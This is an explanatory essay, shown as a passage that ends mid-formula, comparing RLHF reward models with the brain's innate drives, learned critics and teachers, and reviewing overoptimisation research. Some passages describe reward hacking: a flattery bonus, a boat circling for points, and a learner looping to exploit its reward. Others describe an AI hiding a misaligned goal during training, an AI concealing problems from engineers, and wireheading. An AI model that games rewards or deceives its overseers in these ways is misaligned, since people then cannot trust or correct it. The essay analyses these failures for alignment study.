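*Two subsystems*, part of an introductory series on brain-like AI, divides the brain by whether a region "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. It estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies most of its circuits, which run reflexes and supply the rewards.

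The two subsystems cannot easily exchange information. Mice, for example, seem to have an innate circuit that makes them run when a dark shape, which may be a diving bird, expands overhead. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this circuit out of the visual cortex. Each mouse's visual experience determines which cortical neurons represent a bird, so the genome cannot specify a connection to them in advance. The Steering Subsystem therefore has its own cruder sensory systems, such as the superior colliculus for vision.

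Crude senses are enough to detect a diving bird or a sweet taste, but a person can also feel dread at the word "redundancy", which no innate circuit could recognise. Byrnes explains this with learned circuits that he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

For example, when a child first tastes a lemon, an innate reflex makes her mouth water. One thought assessor learns to predict this reflex using signals from large parts of the cortex, including neurons that respond to the sight of the lemon. Activity in those neurons predicts the reflex well, so their connections to the assessor get stronger. Soon the sight of a lemon makes her mouth water, and eventually the thought of one does. The brainstem receives only a prediction that it is about to trigger salivation, and still has no representation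 of a lemon.

Marblestone's article in Asterisk applies the same idea to laughter. Babies laugh when they detect a little danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. As the child grows, an assessor that learns to predict laughter can pick up more abstract combinations of danger and safety, until a joke about a tax inspection also triggers laughter.

Byrnes identifies the critic as the thought assessor that predicts valence, which is roughly how good a thought or plan is overall. If someone considers walking to a café, the critic predicts the plan's valence, and the Steering Subsystem can either use that prediction or override it. An override, such as one caused by pain from a blister, brings in new information from the body. Without an override, the brain treats the prediction as the actual valence, which affects what the person does. The critic is then learning from its own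 predictions, as when the tone gained value from the light.

Byrnes presents the model as his own view of the evidence, and neuroscientists would dispute several parts of it. It resembles the triune brain, a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a mammalian neocortex sits on top of a reptilian core. Neuroscientists have rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three of its layers. Byrnes also rejects it, and replies that his model doesn't need a new brain on top of an old one, since both of his subsystems are ancient and have grown. This answers the evolutionary objection, but it leaves open whether the line between learned and innate circuits is as sharp as he draws it. The neuroscientist David Linden also disagrees with Byrnes about one of his main pieces of evidence, the brain's duplicate systems for processing the senses. Linden considers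 them an example of clumsy design, whereas Byrnes thinks any designer would need both.

Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but says that its details are far from validated. Some evidence fits it. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect many specialised innate circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so a brain can train several predictors on different signals. Neither finding shows that humans have thought assessors, or that one of them handles embarrassment.

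### How fast each evaluator changes

On this picture, some of the brain's evaluators are nearly as fixed as a reward model and others change all the time.

| Evaluator | What determines it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drives such as the aversion to pain | Mostly the genome | The rule changes little over a lifetime |
| Hunger, thirst and the appetite for salt | A mostly innate rule that takes the state of the body as an input | The reward can change within minutes; the rule stays much the same |
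| Drives that strengthen at puberty | The genome, through hormones | Over several years, on a biological schedule |
| A standard learned from others, such as a young songbird's memory of its tutor's song | Experience early in life | Quickly at first, then probably much less |
| Critics and other thought assessors | Drives, plus the individual's own experience | For life |

Hunger changes an input to the reward function, though it can look like a change in the function itself. A biscuit may be worth a lot to a child before dinner and almost nothing afterwards, but the rule "food is good when the body is short of energy" stays the same. According to Byrnes, an innate response to undernourishment makes food more rewarding, and it also lowers fertility and sensitivity to pain.

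Puberty is closer to a real change in the reward function. Romantic attention may matter little to a child of nine and preoccupy her at fifteen. One could also call this a fixed programme with a timetable. Either way, the child does not trigger puberty by finding a way to exploit her earlier rewards. Her drives change while her policy changes, but mostly not in response to it, so they do not co-adapt with it as a critic does.

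"Mostly innate" also allows for some learning. Marblestone notes that the hypothalamus and brainstem can rewire to some extent throughout life, though much less than the cortex can. Some of the circuitry for learning may itself be innate. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports wiring that compares one prediction with the next. A critic could therefore keep revising its predictions while its learning rule stays fixed.

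### Rats that have to find out what they like

A critic that never stops learning can still be badly out of date if the animal hasn't experienced what changed. In one experiment on incentive learning, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned. The rats used the lever no more than the chain, even though thirst should have made them prefer the lever.

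Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty before the training, without any lever or chain. In the test, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Byrnes (2024) describes this work in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* and draws the natural conclusion that rats have to learn from direct experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

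But rats don't always need the experience. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge put rats in a cage where a small stick came out of the wall for eight seconds, and then a device squirted extremely salty water into their mouths. The rats quickly came to dislike the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected them with chemicals that produce a powerful craving for salt. The rats had never been short of salt, but the next time the stick appeared, they ran over and gnawed it.

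Byrnes attributes the difference to what information reaches the Steering Subsystem. The stick came immediately before the salt, so it triggered a thought assessor that predicts the taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, and this rule overrode the critic's low estimate of the stick's value. A rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the dispenser and push open a flap to reach the sugar water. By Byrnes's account, specific predictions such as "salt is coming" fade quickly over delays like this. Only the critic's general estimate remained, and the critic had never been trained on sugar water and thirst together.

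This explanation came after the fact, and the two experiments differ in other ways, but a detail that Balleine noticed in 1992 supports it. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they did not open the flap. The change in hunger immediately affected the action right next to the food but not the earlier one.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His critic had still assigned watermelon a high value that morning because nothing had yet happened to change it.

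### Children and a caregiver's rewards

Most of what parents reward has no obvious connection to food or pain, and parents aren't always there to reward it. According to the critic's equation, the value a child learns from these rewards should fade once they stop. If a child tidies her toys because her father praises her, each time she tidies without praise is like a light that isn't followed by juice. If her critic keeps learning with α at 0.5, the value of tidying halves each time and is close to zero within a week.

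*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) demonstrates the problem in a simulation and suggests a solution. A learner moves around a small grid containing a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the learner reaches the square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. A standard reinforcement learner trained with PPO soon stops going to the square, because it would be penalized for walking there without getting a reward.

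The solution is to give the learner another network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward for each action and supplies that reward once the caregiver has gone. The learner then keeps reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver stays. It also copes with grids that have more obstacles than those it trained on, because it can keep practising there without supervision. In another version, the caregiver rewards the learner only when a second character reaches the square. A boulder blocks that character's path until the learner moves it, and the learner keeps helping after the caregiver leaves.

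The extra network is a learned reward function, not a critic, because it estimates only the reward for the present action. Once the caregiver has gone, no more social rewards arrive to train it, so it works well only if it is accurate by then. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the network a twelfth of the usual training data, the learner's internal reward kept rising while it reached the square less and less often. The learner had learned to walk in loops and collect reward from the network's mistakes.

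In this model, a child would keep her values after leaving home because part of her evaluation had stopped updating, and that part could be exploited if it was poor. However, the simulation uses no data from children, and its caregiver disappears completely and all at once, whereas real children still get reactions from friends, teachers and strangers. An inborn liking for approval, combined with a critic that can anticipate what absent people would think, might explain much of the same behaviour without a separate learned reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that cultures differ a lot in what people find rewarding. For example, some people find spicy food painful, while others find food without spice bland. This shows that learning shapes likes and dislikes, but not which component does the learning.

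### Songbirds and their own mistakes

The best biological evidence for a learned standard comes from the zebra finch, a small Australian songbird. A young male memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises thousands of times until his own song matches. He gets no food for singing a good note, so he has to judge his own performance. His genes can't contain the standard, because each tutor's song is different.

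The brain areas involved are fairly well known. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, found neurons in young finches whose firing depended on how closely the bird's own syllables resembled the tutor's. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, studied an area that sends signals to the dopamine neurons. Neurons there responded to distorted sound while a bird was singing but not while it was silent, and damage to the area impaired learning. The next stage is Area X, the part of the striatum that deals with song, and young finches copy their tutors badly if researchers deplete the dopamine there (*Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, 2025).

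How the bird acquires the standard is less clear. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that a single circuit both memorises the tutor's song and detects errors. In their computer model, the circuit receives the sound of the tutor's song along with timing signals from a region that controls singing. It learns to use the timing signals to cancel the expected sound at each moment. When the bird later sings, the same signals cancel the tutor's version of each note, so little activity remains unless he sings the note wrong. The activity left by a wrong note is the error signal.

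Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches, some of whose syllables they had disrupted with bursts of noise. A version that learned through inhibitory neurons fitted best. They also used the model's error signal to train a simple artificial learner, which learned to reproduce the tutor's song accurately. One of the eLife reviewers of *Correctness is its own reward* thought this showed that the error signal contains enough information to learn the song, since the artificial learner is much simpler than a bird. The same reviewer noted that the paper doesn't yet explain why learning through inhibitory neurons matters so much.

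The bird acquires his song standard early in life, but his predictions about his singing continue to develop. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, analysed dopamine in five young finches over about four weeks of practice. The dopamine at first tended to peak near the end of the song phrase, and the peak gradually moved to the beginning. This resembles the shift from juice to light, except that a well-sung phrase seems to replace the juice and the start of the phrase seems to replace the light.

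Xiao and Roberts then worked with 17 adults whose songs had long been stable. Over about nine days, they briefly suppressed dopamine release in Area X while the birds sang. Suppression near the start or end of the phrase significantly degraded the song in seven of ten birds, while suppression in the middle did so in only one of seven. The damage built up slowly and was often worst after the suppression had stopped. Some birds lost nearly every syllable they had learned. In five other birds, extra dopamine at the same points had no detectable effect on the song. Dopamine near the start of a phrase thus seems necessary to keep an old song intact.

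## Which part of the brain a reward model corresponds to

A reward model could correspond to the brain's innate drives, to the critic that learns to predict them, or to a child's parent or teacher. The choice matters because a frozen reward model looks fairly similar to a drive but very different from a critic, which never stops learning.

| | Reward model | Innate drives | Critic | Parent or teacher |
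|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed while the learner learns? | Yes, for a stage of training | Nearly, for a lifetime | No | No |
| Where do its labels come from? | Judgements by people or other models | It has none; natural selection shapes the rule | Rewards from the drives, and its own later predictions | The adult's experience and culture |
| Shares representations with the learner? | Often starts from the same language model, then separates | Mostly not | Yes, it draws on the same cortex as the learner's plans | No |
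| Does an outside signal correct it? | Only when engineers gather new judgements and retrain it | The body changes its inputs within minutes; selection changes the rule over generations | Yes, through the drives | Yes, including the child's reactions |

### Three candidates

A reward model's role in training is most like that of the innate drives, because both provide scores that learning doesn't change. Just as touching a hot pan hurts a child whatever she believes about pans, a frozen reward model gives a particular answer the same score no matter how the policy has changed.

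On this comparison, most of the difference in timing disappears, but the two evaluators still respond to different things. Pain responds to heat and injury, and a burn is as bad for a thirteen-year-old as for a three-year-old. A reward model responds to text, and its scores can become less reliable as the policy's answers change. A program that checks the answer to an equation is more like pain in this respect. An innate drive for approval, if people have one, would be more vulnerable than pain, because a child can keep finding new ways to win approval without deserving it.

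The learners also differ in what they know when reward learning begins. Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* (2026) that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which he considers unlike anything in biology. A chatbot's policy can write a decent answer before the reward model scores anything. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the critic starts out random, so the drives have to shape a person's motives from the beginning.

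A reward model resembles a critic in that both are learned networks that generalise from examples and judge things before the consequences arrive. For example, a reward model scores the reply about dogs and grapes before anyone acts on it. If people's preferences come largely from their critics, a reward model is a sort of snapshot of its annotators' critics.

The difference in timing is large here. If an annotator who thinks a few grapes won't hurt a dog later sees a friend's dog fall ill from eating them, she will judge the next answer differently, while the fixed reward model will still score answers according to her old opinion. But a reward model doesn't play a critic's role in training, because rewards correct a critic's predictions and nothing in an ordinary training run corrects the reward model. When RLHF includes a true critic, such as PPO's value network, that critic is a separate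 component that learns from the reward model's scores.

A parent or teacher is the best comparison for the source of a reward model's judgements, which come from adults who already have values. The comparison also fits how much information the judgements carry. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* describes how the computer scientist David Ackley ranked teachers by how much they tell the learner. A strong teacher explains what the learner should know, while a weak teacher may not know the material but can say whether a guess is right or getting closer. A reward model is a weak teacher, because it returns a number without an explanation. A parent can teach in both ways, and can also ask why the child did something.

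A parent's praise affects a child less directly than a reward model's score affects the policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that an animal's rewards always arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. The child's brain has to turn praise into reward, so praise from a stranger who wants something may do little for her, even if the words are the same as her father's. RLHF uses the reward model's score directly to update the policy.

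Parents also change their standards as the child grows, so a frozen reward model is more like a record of how a parent used to react. The simulated learner that predicted its caregiver's rewards after the caregiver left had a very similar component. The zebra finch's memory of his tutor's song is a partial biological example. Neither example shows that human morality works this way.

The comparison with drives is the most useful one for understanding how an evaluator's mistakes affect a learner, because the role of drives matches what the reward model does during training. The critic still matters because many people would expect an evaluator that keeps learning to detect when the reward has gone wrong.

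### Why a critic inherits errors in the reward

Suppose r is the reward that people really want a learner to maximise, and r̂ is the flawed reward it receives. For a given policy, the true value V of a situation s satisfies the standard equation, which appears, for example, in Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

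As before, s′ is the next situation and γ the discount factor. E is the average over what the policy might do and what might happen next. A critic that trains on the flawed reward until its predictions are exactly right for that reward satisfies the same equation with r̂ in place of r:

V̂(s) = E[r̂ + γV̂(s′)].

Both averages are over the same policy in the same world, so one equation can be subtracted from the other:

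V̂(s) − V(s) = E[(r̂ − r) + γ(V̂(s′) − V(s′))].

The difference on the right is the same quantity one step later. Replacing it with its own equation, again and again, gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = E[(r̂₀ − r₀) + γ(r̂₁ − r₁) + γ²(r̂₂ − r₂) + …].

The critic's error is therefore the expected discounted sum of all errors in the reward from now on. More experience doesn't reduce this error, because the critic has already learned everything it can from the flawed reward.

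For example, say a reward model scores answers correctly except that it adds 0.2 for each flattering sentence. A user asks for comments on a cover letter. At first the policy's answers have an average quality of 1.5 and contain one flattering sentence, so they score 1.7 on average. A useful sentence adds 0.1 to an answer's quality, while a flattering one adds nothing. Replacing a useful sentence with a flattering one therefore raises the score by 0.1, so training pushes the policy to do it. After four replacements, the answers' average quality has fallen to 1.1, but their average score has risen to 2.1.

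A critic that keeps up with the policy predicts 1.7 at the start of an early answer and 2.1 at the start of a late one. Both predictions match the score, but their error about real quality grows from 0.2 to 1.0 because the late answer contains five flattering sentences instead of one. Each of these sentences adds its full 0.2 when γ is 1, as is natural for a short answer. A critic that had stopped learning early would still predict 1.7 for the late answer, which is further from the score but closer to the real quality.

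Small reward errors can add up over a long task. If the reward is 0.2 too high at every step of a task with no end, the critic's error is 0.2 / (1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.9 and 20 when γ is 0.99. An error that adds the same bonus to every possible course of action doesn't affect the choice between them, but a bonus for flattery favours some over others.

Learning critics alone therefore don't explain why people cope with crude rewards. A critic can correct its own outdated guesses, but something else has to correct an error in the reward. In the flattery example, new comparisons in which people choose the plainer answers could do this. In the brain, a different drive might do it, as when hunger makes an afternoon of pleasant daydreaming less attractive. The drives themselves could also change, but that takes generations.

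### How evolution adjusts a reward function

Engineers fit a reward model by comparing its scores with people's choices. Natural selection shapes an animal's inherited drives without any correct scores for comparison. The animal learns from its drives throughout its life, and a drive spreads if the animals that learn from it tend to leave more descendants, even if the drive looks odd by itself.

In 1991, Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world to study how learning and evolution work together. Agents moved around a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves and learned during the agent's life. The evaluation network rated how good the agent's situation was, and its weights stayed fixed throughout.

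The reinforcement was the change in the rating from one step to the next. If a carnivore came closer and the rating fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the agent became less likely to make the same move in that situation. Nobody specified that carnivores were bad, but an agent whose evaluation network gave higher ratings near carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably die before it had many offspring.

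Kelly quotes Ackley and Littman's finding that learning and evolution together worked better than either alone. However, Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests and left out many details of their simulation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

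| Version of the neural agents | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The order of the first two rows agrees with the original finding, but evolution contributed much less than learning. Adding evolution to learning gained about 60 steps, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. These results are only weak evidence that evolution finds good evaluators quickly. Littman told Kelly that Darwinian evolution is great "if you have evolutionary time". Selection needs many generations, and these runs may have been too short.

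Singh and colleagues make a different objection, that Ackley and Littman evolved the wrong kind of evaluator. They distinguish primary rewards, which evolution has hard-wired, from secondary rewards, which come from learned predictions of the primary ones. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited a network that rated situations and rewarded the agent when the rating rose. An animal's learned value function would normally do this job, but because the agents inherited theirs, they could learn new actions and could not learn to rate situations differently.

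Singh and colleagues instead looked for the best primary reward function and let each agent learn its own values from it. Their definition has two levels:

best reward function = the r that maximises E[F(h)].

Here h is the whole life of an agent that learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, and F measures the fitness of that life. Because F depends on the whole life rather than on individual rewards, the best reward function need not resemble F.

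In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it's thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Many reward functions did better than the obvious choice of rewarding exactly what counts as fitness. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for not being hungry. The 0.04 difference acts as a mild penalty for thirst. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, but when the penalty was too large, agents stayed hydrated and ate too little.

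A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside closed boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

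A reward model could fail a test like this even if it predicts people's choices well. The usual accuracy test measures how well it predicts which of two existing answers people prefer, not what sort of policy it will produce after thousands of updates. A harmless-looking bonus for flattery might barely reduce that accuracy.

Engineers run the second kind of test informally. In the usual routine, as Byrnes describes it, they train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward or the environment if it does the wrong thing. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* collected points by going in circles, and a designer could respond by adding rewards for waypoints along the course. DeepSeek decided to use its reward models only for the last 400 steps because of similar experience. Over many training runs, then, engineers also adapt reward models to the policies those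 models produce, filling the role of natural selection. Byrnes expects this routine to fail once an AI is capable enough to anticipate the correction and hide the problem.

Singh and colleagues searched through the reward functions exhaustively, so their experiments show which rewards would be good for a learner but don't show that evolution would find them. Kanagawa and Doya simulated evolution. Their agents inherited rewards for eating and for moving, both with small mutations, and kept the same rewards for life. Agents with more energy lived longer and had more children.

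In the simulation, sensible rewards for food evolved from random starting values. Some rewards for movement became slightly negative, which saves energy, but others became strongly positive, which can make an agent rush about and forage inefficiently. When the simulation included poor or poisonous food, the rewards for it were also less stable than those for normal food. Evolution produced sensible rewards reliably for what mattered most to survival, but less reliably for the rest. The same may be true of human drives, so a drive that survived selection isn't necessarily well designed.

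### When the environment changes

In Singh and colleagues' food-and-water experiment, the reward function reflects what is true in every environment, such as the need for water, while the learned values reflect what is true in one environment, such as which corner the water is in. If someone moved the water, the agent's values would gradually adjust. If water stopped being necessary, the agent would still find thirst unpleasant and would keep walking to the water until it died, because only its descendants could lose that drive.

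Critics thus adapt to changes in how to get rewards, but not in whether those rewards are still worth getting. If the rewards had become useless, even a critic that tracked the new surroundings perfectly would only make the agent more efficient at getting them.

Evolution may never catch up completely. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an animal's environment includes other animals, which are also learning and evolving. A level of boldness that suits a population of timid animals may be fatal once the others become bold. The best reward function therefore keeps changing. Abrantes and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding each agent directly for the survival and reproduction of its genes, but they note that this is possible only in a simulation, where the reward can come from outside the agent.

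A reward model can become outdated within a single training run, while a human drive may take many generations.

### Where each comparison puts the risk

A real critic can be wrong for two reasons, because it may also predict the reward badly. If C is its estimate,

C − V = (C − V̂) + (V̂ − V).

The first bracket is the error in the critic's prediction of the reward it will receive, which usually shrinks with more experience. The second bracket is the error in the reward itself, which carries over into the critic's predictions.

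Byrnes uses "outer alignment" to mean that the reward function gives high rewards when the AI does what its designers intended, and "inner alignment" to mean that the value function rates a plan in line with the reward it would actually bring. Suppose Tessa punches someone who thinks she is her identical twin, Jessa. The victim's pain is accurate, but feeling nervous around Jessa afterwards is an inner alignment error, because Jessa didn't throw the punch. If the punch had felt pleasant, that would have been an outer alignment error.

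The terms come from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which compares the training process to evolution. In that paper, the inner problem is that the trained system may have goals that differ from the training objective. Byrnes uses the terms somewhat differently, comparing the designer's code to the genome. For him, the inner problem is a mismatch between the reward and the critic within one learner.

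Under Byrnes's definitions, the bonus for flattery is an outer error if the reward model corresponds to innate drives. In that case, a better critic only helps the policy exploit the bonus. If the reward model instead corresponds to a critic, the bonus is an inner error, a bad estimate of what people want, and freezing the model prevents people's reactions from correcting it.

If the reward model corresponds to a teacher, the risk of error begins with the teacher's judgement. Byrnes notes that human feedback is expensive and that people can't always tell whether an AI is doing the right thing, let alone for the right reasons. Teachers who enjoy flattery would rate flattering answers too highly, and retraining the reward model on more of their ratings would preserve that bias.

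Many chatbots now train without a critic, but they can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. DeepMind (2022) describes two hypothetical AI systems that behave identically in training. One tries to do what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but knows that it will be penalised for showing it. Both earn the same rewards, so even a perfect reward function could produce either. In a system without a critic, this error would be in the policy.

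Better inner alignment is not always desirable. A critic that predicted rewards perfectly would assign an extremely high value to a plan to take over the reward signal and set it to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes points out that learning to value this plan improves inner alignment by definition, although no designer would want it.

There is thus a case for stopping a critic's learning before it finds loopholes in the reward function. Byrnes discusses the trade-off in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Continued updates from a flawed reward can teach an AI to exploit the flaws. If the updates stop early, the AI's desires depend more on what it happened to experience first and on how it extends its existing concepts to new situations.

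## What happens when a policy is optimised against a fixed evaluator

Engineers need some idea of when a policy will find the loopholes in its reward so that they can stop training before then. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges.

### How the gold score rises and falls

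The large model was InstructGPT's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as the preferred one. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the large model, with the starting policy's average set to zero on each.

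The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a question, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The network itself doesn't change, but the answers that come out do, and their KL divergence from ordinary answers is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Keeping the best of 10 answers gives 1.4 nats, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

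One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 30, it was an answer about something used for stirring liquids, and with 100, one about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the top answer was a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's, so the gold model's scores for riddles are imperfect too.

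Single questions jump about like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score is roughly

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

Here a and b are positive numbers that the researchers fitted separately for each method and proxy. In both formulas, a sets how much the policy gains at first and b sets how quickly the gains wear off.

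The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

As a hypothetical example for best-of-n, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

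| Answers to choose from | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and choosing the answer the evaluator scores highest out of 24 million is no better than taking the first one.

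For reinforcement learning, let a be 1 and b be 0.5, again as an illustration. The gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = exp(1), about 2.72, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. By 55 nats it has fallen back to its starting value. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to 20 nats. The value of d at the peak grows exponentially with a/b, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training before the gold score starts to fall.

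Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of *b*. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with proxy size, so a larger proxy mostly postponed the decline and did little to increase the early gains.

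### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the reward model's mistakes about as much as the smaller one. The larger policy began with better answers and gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

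This is only partly reassuring. Two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and neither policy could manipulate the reward model on purpose. The paper warns that its formulas may not hold for policies that can.

Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty, the usual protection against overoptimisation, raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but not its gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A large penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it had the same effect on quality as ending the run early.

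Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their algorithm's settings. PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy, and for reasons they couldn't explain, that limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The finding still makes sense, because the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in gold score. A policy can greatly increase its divergence by changing things that affect neither score, such as which of two equally good phrasings it favours. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

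### Noise and unfamiliar answers

A reward model can be wrong in two quite different ways, and only one of them explains why quality falls.

The student with the top mark in an exam is usually good and also a bit lucky, and will probably do slightly worse in a resit. Selecting answers by a noisy score has the same problem, which Gao and colleagues call regressional error. In their simplest model, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An answer's expected gold score is then

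average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then about 1.6 points better than average, and one that scores 3 points above average is about 2.4 points better. The shortfall grows from 0.4 to 0.6, but the second answer is still better than the first. The fraction is always positive, so in this model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, and noise reduces the gain from optimisation without reversing it.

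The result depends on the distribution of the noise. If a reward model occasionally gave a terrible answer an enormous score, the top scores would be mostly errors, and the expected gold score could fall back towards the starting policy's average. But selecting on independent noise can't push it below that average, because a worse answer is never more likely to be selected than a better one with the same noise.

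A real decline therefore requires errors that are related to the characteristics of the answers. Extremal error is a reward model's failure under distribution shift. For example, in other experiments the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They think extremal error is mainly responsible for *b*, while regressional error reduces *a*. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they didn't measure the two errors separately.

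Averaging several judgements of the same answer reduces noise, and noise in a frozen reward model does not grow during training. Extremal error does grow as the policy changes, and correcting it requires judgements of the policy's new answers.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much fresh judgements could help. Suppose engineers divide the same distance d into k equal stretches and train a new reward model for each. Every stretch then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

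d(a − b log d + b log k).

The gain from updating is b × d × log k. In the earlier example (b = 0.5, d = 2.72), using four reward models instead of one would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 3.24. The a term stays the same, and so does the loss from noise. The calculation assumes that a and b keep the same values for every new reward model and that the distances add up. The paper doesn't test the calculation, and it must fail for large k, because otherwise engineers could get unlimited improvement by retraining constantly.

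### How far a fixed set of comparisons can carry a policy

In the same experiments, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the average loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Pure guessing gives a loss of 0.693. More data reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much.

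Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from where it started, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Their model treats possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality, with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any particular question. The exact ceiling is

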